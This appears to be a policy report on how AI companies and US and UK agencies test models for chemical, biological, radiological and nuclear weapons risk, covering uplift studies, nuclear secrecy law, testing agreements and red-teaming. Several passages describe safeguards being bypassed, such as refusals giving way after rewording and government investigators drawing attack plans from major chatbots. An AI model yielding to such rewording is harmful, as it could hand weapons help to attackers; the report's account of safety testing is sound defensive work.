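# How AI Companies and Governments Test AI for Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Risks

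## Why companies and governments test for weapons risks together

Large AI models can provide detailed information about chemistry, microbiology and nuclear physics, some of which might help a person build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Since 2024, several leading AI developers have voluntarily let government bodies in the United States and the United Kingdom test their models for this risk, often before release. The developers need this help because governments hold most of the knowledge needed to judge whether a model's answer would really help someone build a weapon, and the law restricts sharing what they know about nuclear weapons.

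### Four classes of weapon, four different obstacles

A nuclear weapon needs a working design and fissile material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Few states have the industrial plants to make the material, and governments keep the advanced designs secret. The material is the harder obstacle. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information, and the government classified the result. Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* quotes the lesson he drew, that the government should guard plutonium better. The original nuclear science is 80 years old, as Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan* points out, and North Korea built nuclear weapons without a chatbot's help. So a model that explains fission adds almost nothing. The narrower worry is that a model might fill in steps that are still secret for a state or group that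 already has a route to the material.

A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Making one involves little secret science that a model could reveal, and the main defence is to guard the radioactive sources that hospitals and industry use. Chemical weapons range from toxic industrial chemicals that are traded every day to nerve agents, which require controlled ingredients and a skilled chemist.

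Biological weapons are nearly the opposite of nuclear ones in what makes them hard to build. Ordinary laboratories have much of the equipment, and journals publish much of the science. The main barrier for most people is practical skill, such as keeping an organism alive or working out why an experiment failed. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) argues that abilities once confined to state programmes are reaching new actors. It lists several causes, including AI help with biological knowledge, AI design tools, cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation. Cheaper synthesis and automation would keep lowering the barrier even if chatbots refused to answer any questions. A contagious agent also multiplies after release, so even a small attack could do enormous harm.

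Nearly all of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the standard nuclear example that the same physics underlies power reactors and bombs. A model that refused every question about reactors or viruses would be safe in one sense, but it couldn't answer legitimate questions from engineering students and doctors about those subjects.

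### Uplift, and the gap between knowing and doing

Testers care about uplift, the extra ability a person gains from an AI model compared with what they could do without it, usually with the internet alone. In an invented example, 200 people with no laboratory training try to grow a harmless bacterium. One hundred of them can search the internet, and the other hundred can also ask a model. If 30 people succeed in the internet-only group and 45 in the group with the model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. If 30 succeed in each group, the model gave no uplift on this task, even if its answers looked alarming.

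Experiments like this are called human uplift studies. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes them as modelled on medicine's randomised controlled trials. OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory announced one in 2024. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, the government testing centre now called CAISI, uses the same idea throughout and calls it "marginal risk".

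An uplift figure applies only to a particular kind of person, task and baseline. The U.S. AI Safety Institute draft distinguishes states, which have teams of scientists and specialised facilities, from organised violent groups, lone experts, and lone actors with little training. A professional laboratory that can already make a known pathogen gains little from a chatbot's instructions for making it. A novice might gain a lot, or might gain nothing because they cannot carry out the advice. The baseline matters just as much, because a developer that compares each new model only with the previous one could find a small increase every time and miss the cumulative increase.

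Reading about laboratory work doesn't give someone the hands-on skill to do it. Specialists use the term tacit knowledge for what people learn by doing and rarely write down. The draft lists it among the "technical barriers" to a weapon, along with gaps in expertise and the difficulty of troubleshooting. It also lists "operational barriers" (facilities, equipment, money, and suppliers who screen their customers) and "motivational" ones, such as fear of being caught. A model may help someone solve a technical problem or suggest substitutes for equipment they lack, but it cannot provide the facilities.

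An attack is a chain of tasks, and written questions test only some of them. A high score may therefore suggest a danger that more realistic tests do not confirm, but clear failure at one indispensable step is strong evidence that the model could not guide someone through the whole attack. To draw that conclusion, someone has to know which steps are indispensable.

### What each side holds

Companies have the models, the records of what users ask, and the engineers who can retrain a model or remove its refusals. Governments have intelligence on who has tried to get chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and what stopped them. They also have weapons scientists with security clearances, and the buildings and computers those scientists can lawfully use to discuss their work.

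A company can do a fair amount of biological and chemical testing alone, but it can make almost no progress on nuclear testing. For biology and chemistry, it can hire virologists, write questions and grade the answers. It mostly lacks information about the threat, such as which groups pose a danger, which agents they might use and which steps hold them back. Thorough testing also creates a risk, because it may reveal a new way to cause harm that the company then has to keep secret.

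Companies and governments test for nuclear weapons risks together because of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Act defines a category called Restricted Data, which covers all data about designing, making or using atomic weapons and about producing the special nuclear material inside them, except what the government has declassified. Restricted Data is secret from the moment anyone creates it, a rule lawyers call "born secret", whereas most official secrets become secret only when an official classifies them. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) notes that Restricted Data need not come from government research. It is a crime to pass it on with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe it will be used to do so.

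To find out whether its model can produce a working nuclear bomb design, a company has to compare the model's reply with the right answer. Otherwise it cannot tell a dangerous reply from one that is confident but wrong. The right answer is Restricted Data, which the government cannot give to staff without clearances or let them store on ordinary company servers. A retired weapons designer employed by the company might recognise a correct reply but could not lawfully say so, because even a nod would confirm a secret. If the company's own physicists worked out the answer from first principles, they might have created Restricted Data themselves.

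How far the Act applies to AI is debatable. Zhang and Henderson think a model that outputs bomb-making instructions may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it pieced them together from public sources. They rely on *United States v. Progressive*, a 1979 case in which a judge temporarily stopped a magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its writer had assembled from interviews and public material. The precedent is weak because the order was preliminary and binds no other court, and the government dropped the case once similar material had appeared elsewhere. A company could also argue that it was testing for safety and did not intend harm, although Zhang and Henderson point out that the judge more or less presumed guilty knowledge once the government had shown that the information was dangerous. But however a court ruled, the company would still have no lawful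 access to the answers.

When OpenAI assessed its o1 model, it used no classified information or Restricted Data. It acknowledged that it therefore could not assess some steps of weapons development, and wrote that a comprehensive evaluation would need the Department of Energy.

The solution is to bring the model to the government specialists who know the secrets. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, government nuclear specialists began working on a Claude model in a top secret environment in April 2024. They red-teamed it, which means they acted as adversaries and tried to draw harmful help from the model. The public learns little from testing done in secret, and Anthropic did not disclose what the specialists found. The company also has to protect its users' conversations, so it cannot simply let an agency read them. Anthropic has described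 bridging this gap between government secrecy and user privacy as harder than the engineering.

### The public bodies

The specialists in that exercise came from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after the American nuclear stockpile and works against the spread of nuclear weapons. The NNSA is semi-autonomous within the department, according to Defense Daily's *NNSA Teams Up With AI Company on Tool*. The department also owns the national laboratories, such as Los Alamos, which are best known for developing the atomic bomb. They have weapons expertise and can handle classified work. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* describes a federal push, formalised in 2025, for the laboratories to also collaborate with leading AI companies on scientific research.

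CAISSI is the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name that Reuters uses in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The new name matches an executive order by President Trump that renames AI "super intelligence". *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) reports on NASA's rush to comply. Recent American documents therefore write "SI" instead of "AI".

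According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons are not on that list, which fits the law, because testing a model properly against nuclear secrets is classified work.

CAISI also chairs the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), an interagency group through which security agencies and national laboratories test AI models together. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health among the founding members. Ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories also joined, including Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL,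 2024). By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. It has worked with CAISI from early on, and NIST lists a pre-deployment evaluation, meaning a test of a model before its public release, among the two institutes' joint projects.

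### Measuring, testing safeguards and monitoring

Government testing of a model for weapons risk covers three different jobs, though people often talk about it as a single activity. A good result in one job is only weak evidence about the others.

Measuring capability means finding out how much a model could help someone trying to build a weapon if it had no safeguards. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so a tester using the public product might get only refusals and learn nothing about the model's underlying knowledge. Testers therefore want a reduced-safeguard version, which is a copy of the model with some or all refusals and filters removed.

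To test safeguards, testers attack a model's refusals and filters, so these must be switched on. U.S. AI Safety Institute staff called such protections "often underdeveloped and brittle" in January 2025, since a model that declined a harmful request would often comply after some rewording. In November 2026, Dille (2026) reported in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* that investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, had still been able to get detailed attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. This finding is about safeguards. Testing for uplift would require a comparison group, to see whether the investigators could have drawn up equally good plans with a search engine.

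Monitoring means watching how people use a model once it is in service. The usual tool is a classifier, which automatically labels conversations as concerning or benign. Anthropic and the NNSA have built one for nuclear topics. Telling the two apart is difficult because a legitimate researcher and a would-be bomb-maker may ask much the same question (Axios, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, 2025). Monitoring also covers only conversations that pass through a company's own systems. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone with enough hardware can run a copy out of the developer's sight, so the developer has to rely almost entirely on testing before release.

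### Dates from 2024 to 2026

- **April 2024:** The NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment.
- **August 2024:** Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with CAISSI, then the US AI Safety Institute, to test their models for national security risks before release.
- **20 November 2024:** The Commerce Department announced the TRAINS Taskforce.
- **21 August 2025:** Anthropic and the NNSA made their nuclear classifier public.
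- **28 October 2026:** The data company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of chemistry tests meant to help agencies judge a model's risk. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) carried the news.
- **24 November 2026:** CAISSI put out draft guidance on how to measure uplift, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened to public comment until 22 February 2027.

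## What the testing agreements ask of each side

Government testers can download an openly published model like anyone else, but they get access to an unreleased one only if its developer agrees. In the United States, that consent rests on agreements between CAISI and five companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The full texts do not appear to be public, so outsiders have to rely on two NIST announcements, a few remarks from spokespeople, and the presidential documents that set out what agencies were to test for. The announcements mix promises with descriptions of usual practice, so their exact wording matters.

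### The 2024 memoranda

Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with CAISSI in August 2024. Such a memorandum records what the two parties intend to do. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes both memoranda as not legally binding.

The central term, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, is that the institute will "receive access to major new models" before and after their public release. NIST did not explain which models count as major, how long before release access starts, or whether testers get a version with reduced safeguards. Under the published wording, a company that gave testers the finished model two days before launch would have met this term. That is enough time to run a set of questions, but it leaves the developer almost no time to retrain the model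 in response.

Access after release is also useful because people keep finding new ways around a model's refusals, and a developer may later add tools, such as web search, that change what the model can do.

The government's commitments are just as loose. CAISI "plans to provide feedback" on possible safety improvements, working closely with UK AISI, and the parties will jointly research how to measure and reduce risks. The announcement doesn't require companies to act on the feedback. It also refers to "a range of risk areas" without naming any class of weapon.

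### The 2026 agreements

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, also says that the parties to the older partnerships had renegotiated them to reflect the Commerce secretary's directives and the president's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson confirming that the Anthropic and OpenAI deals "reflect updated MOUs". (Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* describes the three new deals as the renegotiated ones, which fits NIST's wording less well.) All five companies therefore probably work on similar terms, although nobody has published what changed in the Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda.

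NIST's 2026 announcement is more specific than the one from 2024. Both describe access before and after release, but the 2026 announcement adds that developers "frequently provide" models with safeguards reduced or removed. That wording describes a usual practice, so a developer could send only the safeguarded version of its next model without breaking any publicly known commitment.

The agreements also "support testing in classified environments", which nuclear testing depends on and biological testing can benefit from. Again, the wording allows this testing but does not require it. Nextgov/FCW reported that the models "will be tested in classified environments", but NIST said only that they could be.

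Evaluators from across the government "may participate" in CAISI's tests, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. So when a company signs one agreement with a standards agency, biodefence specialists or weapons laboratories may also examine its model. This arrangement spares companies a separate negotiation with each agency, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made CAISI their main point of contact for testing. But the expertise behind a given test depends on which evaluators take part, and the announcement contains no rule about that.

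NIST's release refers only to national security in general, without naming specific risks. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says the agreements focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. That list matches CAISI's description of its work and omits nuclear and radiological weapons. Nuclear specialists can still test a model through TRAINS and the classified settings, or through a developer's separate dealings with the NNSA.

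By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. It is unclear from this total how many took place before release, or how many, if any, concerned biology or chemistry. A cyber test of a released model and a month of biological red-teaming would each count as one evaluation.

The agreements' stated purpose has also changed. In 2024 NIST wrote about safety research and ways to mitigate risks. In 2026 it added that the agreements help the government understand "the state of international AI competition", and it described the changes companies make after testing as "voluntary product improvements". NIST named UK AISI as a partner in the 2024 announcement but did not mention it in the 2026 one. CAISI has since taken on other kinds of partners, including the data company Scale AI, whose chemistry tests FedScoop covered in October.

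### Veto, publication and refusal

Neither announcement mentions a power to block or delay a release. An unpublished clause could grant one, but a secret veto would be very odd for a measurement agency working under a voluntary memorandum. If CAISI finds that a model gives serious help with a pathogen, it can tell the company and other agencies, and the company then decides what to do.

There is no mention of a right to publish results either. CAISI has published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, but it didn't need an agreement to test them because DeepSeek releases its models openly. The evaluation is therefore poor evidence of how free CAISI is to publish results on its partners' models. NIST gave neither names nor findings for the unreleased American models among the 40. Some secrecy would be sensible even if the agreements gave CAISI broad rights to publish,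 since a detailed report on how a model helps with a weapon could help someone build one.

A non-binding memorandum gives the government no remedy if a company withholds a model, but the company might still have reasons to cooperate. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, writing for the law firm Skadden in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, expect companies that stay out of the June 2026 order's voluntary scheme to be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts and getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources. The government also has stronger powers outside any testing agreement. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to an advanced model, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide for people considering government work. Export controls are a poor substitute for a right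 of inspection, though, because they can keep a model from foreign customers but don't give biologists access to a version with reduced safeguards.

Davis Wright Tremaine raises the opposite worry about the same scheme, that officials might use early access to extract concessions from developers without any formal rule. Both concerns arise because hardly any of the bargaining takes place in public. Industry seems comfortable with the agreements being voluntary. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, praised the May agreements and called CAISI "the right institutional home" for this work.

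### The lost order to test for nuclear risks

The agreements specify what access companies give agencies. Agencies take their instructions for using that access from presidential documents, which have changed a good deal since 2024.

President Biden issued the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, on 24 October 2024. It directed CAISI to test models for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks, among others, and the Energy Department to test them for nuclear risks, as the law firm Covington (2024) noted.

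The nuclear task was unusually specific. The memorandum gave the NNSA 120 days to develop "the capability to perform rapid systematic testing" of whether models could create or worsen nuclear and radiological risks, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*. The NNSA had to work with CAISSI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and cybersecurity. According to the R Street Institute, a think tank, the memorandum required classified and unclassified testing, red-teaming, and a secure way to transfer models to the testers. Without secure transfer, no company would want to send its most valuable file to a government computer.

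Biden first gave the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and CAISSI 210 days to draw up a roadmap for classified evaluations of biological threats. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) notes that the roadmap had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the evaluations for "offensive capability development". A government laboratory that studies how an AI model might help make a pathogen can look to other countries as if it is developing weapons.

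Both deadlines, in February and May 2025, fell after Biden left office. On 5 June 2026 President Trump revoked all of NSM-25 and the guidance issued under it, replacing them with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) justifies the change by calling the old memorandum outdated and a burden on American adoption of AI.

The public text of the new memorandum drops the nuclear testing task. Trump told the Energy Department to help plan secure computing centres and an AI "test range", and to form partnerships with companies that may include joint red-teaming, but those partnerships are meant to protect American AI from theft. The memorandum's testing methods are for checking whether security agencies can rely on the systems they want to use, not whether a model could help someone build a bomb. Trump also ordered a classified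 annex within 90 days, by early September 2026, which could include a weapons-testing task.

The NNSA never needed NSM-25 to test AI models, so the loss matters less than it might seem. It began red-teaming Claude six months before Biden signed the memorandum, and the 2026 CAISSI agreements allow for classified work. But there is no longer, at least publicly, a duty to test, with a deadline and a named agency that Congress or a journalist could hold to it. An agency that is allowed but not required to test may well neglect the work when its budget is tight. Officials do still see the Department of Energy as well suited to the task. Horizon reports that in mid-2025 Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, named it as one of the places that could evaluate CBRN risks.

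### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, released in July 2025 between the two memoranda, gave CAISI the lead in working with developers to evaluate their models for national security risks. The renegotiated agreements are supposed to reflect this plan, which kept the voluntary approach that CAISI had used since 2024.

The same plan took a tougher line on DNA synthesis. Companies that make DNA to order can screen both the sequences and the customers, which is one of the last points for stopping a would-be attacker who already has good instructions. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the plan ties the screening requirement to federal funding and calls for enforcement rather than voluntary assurances. The administration was therefore willing in principle to compel parts of the biological supply chain, but not AI developers. However, the revised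 screening policy, due in August 2025, had still not appeared as of August 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*, which summarised reporting by The Washington Post.

### The June 2026 order

The most prominent of these documents is the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up two things.

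The first is a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests with a threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model crosses the threshold and becomes a "covered frontier model". The second is a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", a small group that the developer and the government choose together. The government could therefore see a model well before the public does. The order expressly rules out any reading that would create a licence, a permit or compulsory clearance for new models. Levi and colleagues point out that it sets no penalty for developers that stay out.

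An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days. The White House postponed a signing ceremony on 21 May over concerns that the order could hurt American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, and the final version cut the period to 30 days. Davis Wright Tremaine found no other substantive difference between the two versions. Thirty days is enough for question sets and a fair amount of red-teaming, but would be very tight for an experiment in which volunteers do laboratory work.

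The benchmark in the order's classified testing of advanced models for national security assesses "advanced cyber capabilities", and no part of the order mentions chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that was very good at virology but mediocre at hacking could therefore fall below the threshold for becoming a covered model.

The choice of agencies fits the order's cyber focus. The Energy Department has no task under the order, and NIST, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role. Horizon reports that some observers were surprised by how small CAISI's role was, and that OpenAI argued for a civilian agency rather than an intelligence agency to do the evaluations. When Axios' *AI+ Government* asked the Commerce Department about CAISI's absence, a spokesperson declined to answer.

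### What the agencies produced after 60 days

The deadline for the framework was 1 August 2026. Two days later, a White House official said it had been finished on time, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Fortune (2026) reported that staff briefed companies on 4 August and that those at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Three sources told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish the framework (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). On 10 September, CBS News reported that it was still unpublished (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

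Public knowledge of the agreements' contents comes mainly from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on unnamed people briefed on the White House meetings or familiar with the discussions. They said the government would keep the models in high-security environments and log everyone who used them, and that officials from several agencies would take part in the review. They also said officials encouraged companies to hand over versions close to the ones they meant to release, which makes sense because testing an early version may reveal little about the finished model.

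The framework reportedly excludes open models, whose weights the developer publishes. Excluding them is a mistake for weapons risks, because testing before release matters most for models that the developer cannot monitor or fix afterwards. The exclusion applies only to this framework, so a developer of open models could still go to CAISSI for testing.

No public source shows that the agencies added biology to the benchmark. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) described the finished product as cybersecurity tests that measure hacking ability. Two other reports leave some room for doubt. Axios's sources said the framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and "national security risks", without clearly defining either. That is broader than the order's wording, and an official could interpret it broadly enough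 to include biology. Semafor reported that the framework was expected to mirror evaluations already under way, and CAISI's existing work includes biology and chemistry. Because the benchmark is classified, the agencies could have added biology without announcing it.

The visible activity on biology happened separately. In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on several briefings about biological risks between OpenAI, the White House and half a dozen agencies. It also mentioned a new White House initiative, first reported by Politico, involving the cybersecurity office and a senior health official. Neither the briefings nor the initiative requires testing. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that on 29 September the White House also published an accord of voluntary safety commitments with six companies.

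Even people who accept the order's aims have criticised the secrecy. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes that independent, federally funded research centres check the assessments. The idea seems workable because these centres have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers, although an extra reviewer would use up part of the 30 days.

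The June order changed very little for CBRN testing. The CAISI agreements remain the main public arrangement for testing biological and chemical risks, and testing for nuclear risks depends on what the NNSA and individual companies agree to.

### The British arrangement

UK AISI works with leading developers on the same basic terms. It tests their models for safety and security risks before release, and Levi and colleagues stress that this arrangement is "currently voluntary". Because UK AISI depends on developers' consent, it cannot insist on seeing a model, so Davis Wright Tremaine overstates its power when it writes of British and European institutes with "direct oversight and review" of advanced models.

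Levi and colleagues also consider the British government's role more institutionalised than the American one, but their comparison is with the June order's framework, which did not yet exist when they wrote. The contrast with the CAISSI agreements is weaker, because CAISSI had by then been testing models for well over a year and had completed dozens of evaluations. The clearer difference is stability. Britain has kept model testing in one institute since 2023, whereas the US government has redistributed the work with each new presidential document.

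The American and British systems may also conflict. The trusted partners under the June framework are not public, and Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify. The British government did not respond to Axios's questions. If UK AISI does not qualify, a company that joins the American framework may have to check whether the confidentiality terms still let it show British testers the same model before launch.

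### Who may do what

| Arrangement | What the developer does | What the government may do | CBRN risks covered | Power to block a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, August 2024 (since updated) | Gives access to "major new models" before and after release | Test, do joint research, suggest improvements | None named in the announcement | None announced |
| CAISSI agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | Gives access before and after release, often to reduced-safeguard versions | Test, including in classified settings; bring in other agencies through TRAINS | Biological and chemical | None announced |
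| NSM-25, October 2024 (revoked June 2026) | No known duty to hand over a model | NNSA to build nuclear and radiological testing; CAISSI to test for other risks | All four, divided between agencies | None known |
| Executive order, June 2026 | May give access for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | NSA designates models using a classified cyber benchmark | None in the order | Order rules out compulsory licensing or clearance |
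| UK AISI | Gives access by consent | Test before release for safety and security risks | Varies by agreement | None under a voluntary arrangement |

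## Tests of models by government experts

In an expert test, people who know how a weapon works question a model and judge whether its answers would help someone build one. Unlike a fixed list of questions, an expert can press the model on a vague reply or spot the one correct detail in an otherwise wrong answer. Government experts also run separate tests in which they attack models' safeguards. Most of what the public knows about either kind of test comes from AI companies.

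### The NNSA's nuclear tests of Claude

In April 2024, NNSA specialists began working with Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet inside a top secret environment, where both their questions and the model's answers could stay. Users' questions normally travel to the company's servers, but a specialist's question could itself reveal what a weapons designer considers important. Axios reported that Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, to prepare Claude for government use. Anthropic believed that nobody had put a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) in such an environment before.

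The specialists then looked for ways people could misuse Claude, including to develop weapons. Wendin Smith, the NNSA official responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, spoke of outputs that could pose "nuclear or radiological risks", so the tests seem to have covered two of the four CBRN classes. Unlike Anthropic's staff, these testers could lawfully check Claude's replies against classified information.

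The pilot was due to run for about ten months, until February 2025, which gave the NNSA time to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet as well. Testing a second model shows whether the risk is growing from one version to the next. But Anthropic had released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and the pilot was still under way in November. By then the specialists' findings could improve the model's safeguards but could no longer delay its release.

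Officials then had to share the results outside the secret environment. Anthropic's engineers without security clearances could not lawfully receive Restricted Data, so officials had to make sure that any feedback contained none. Axios' account doesn't describe how they did this. The most usable feedback would probably lack detail. For example, officials might tell the company to block a certain group of answers without explaining which of them were correct. Engineers could follow that advice, but they would have no way to check it.

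Anthropic did not publish the findings, but told Axios it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests. The published account also leaves out how many specialists took part, how many hours they spent, and whether they had a version of Claude with reduced safeguards. The last omission matters most, because refusals from the ordinary product would have revealed little about Claude's underlying knowledge.

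### Chemical and biological tests by CAISI and UK AISI

Chemical and biological testing involves fewer legal obstacles, and more than one public body does it. The clearest account of CAISI's role is in *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), an OpenAI announcement reposted on another website. It reports that by September 2025 CAISI had been evaluating OpenAI's models for more than a year in "cyber, chemical-biological, and other national security-relevant domains". From May 2025, UK AISI staff red-teamed OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in GPT-5 and in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for users.

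The American body measured what OpenAI's models could do and the British body tried to bypass their safeguards, so neither body's results could replace the other's.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how both institutes repeatedly tested the company's Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to catch attempts to get round a model's refusals. They tested several versions, including on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before their release. They found a range of weaknesses, which Anthropic fixed or used to improve its safeguards. Anthropic's account doesn't separate chemical or biological findings from the rest, and it gives no results on the models' knowledge.

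NIST said in May 2026 that CAISI had carried out more than 40 evaluations. UK AISI had tested more than 30 models since November 2023, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. These totals can't be used to rank the two institutes, because a single model might go through several evaluations.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on two years of tests, was its first public analysis. UK AISI acknowledged that it had previously shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. Private reporting has some value, since a company can fix a safeguard and a minister can prepare for a threat without publication. The public report covers general trends, which serves a different purpose from an assessment of the model that a company is about to release.

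### Government tests in the newest system cards

Developers usually accompany each major model with a system card, a long technical document about the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. A government test would naturally be reported there. The cards from autumn 2026 describe work by UK AISI in dedicated sections under alignment, which concerns whether a model behaves as its developers intend. These sections are of little help with CBRN risk, because weapons testing examines what a person could do with the model.

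On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a section-by-section review of the models' system card, lists UK AISI's testing under alignment.

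The biology results that Mowshowitz quotes come from exercises with expert participants, and they include the kind of detail that is missing from accounts of government tests. In a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of the 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, Mythos 5.2. In another, about rare earths, 14 of 16 thought the same. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for submissions made with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

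These results rely on participants' guesses about how they would have done without the model, which are much weaker evidence than a comparison group. The low feasibility scores also suggest that the model saved people time on plans that mostly would not have worked. People outside government can't check the NNSA's tests for similar weaknesses because no figures from those tests are public.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, includes a long section on biological and chemical capabilities. OpenAI rated both of its new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, at its own "High" risk level in this category. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, highlights some of the newer tests. OpenAI ran two of them itself, including one in which a model had to predict the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments from seven academics. A private firm, Sequitur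 Research, ran another, in which GPT-6.2 Astra worked through simulated laboratory tasks with harmless organisms.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) also has a section on UK AISI's alignment findings, and another on the institute's work on monitorability, meaning how easily people can detect bad behaviour in a model.

These alignment sections don't show whether government chemists or biologists also tested the same models. CAISI may well have done such tests, since both companies signed testing agreements with it. But the published terms of those agreements don't require a developer to mention such a test in its card, let alone give the testers' conclusion. Google's reports raise a similar problem. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which predates Gemini 4, names CBRN as one of four areas of severe risk that the company's framework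 covers. But the fact that a company considers a risk doesn't show which outsiders, if any, have examined it.

### What sustained access adds

Anthropic's main lesson from working with the institutes was that testers find more complex weaknesses through a long, close collaboration than through one-off evaluations. Its engineers gave the testers versions of the model ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, along with internal documents about the safeguards. The two sides were in touch daily during critical phases. Anthropic is judging a partnership it wants to continue, but its conclusion is plausible because testers new to a system spend much of a short test learning how it works.

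A second round also lets testers check whether a fix worked. SecureBio, a private organisation that tests models for biological risk, gives an unusually full example in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It reports that it received the model on 26 October and sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. It received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release.

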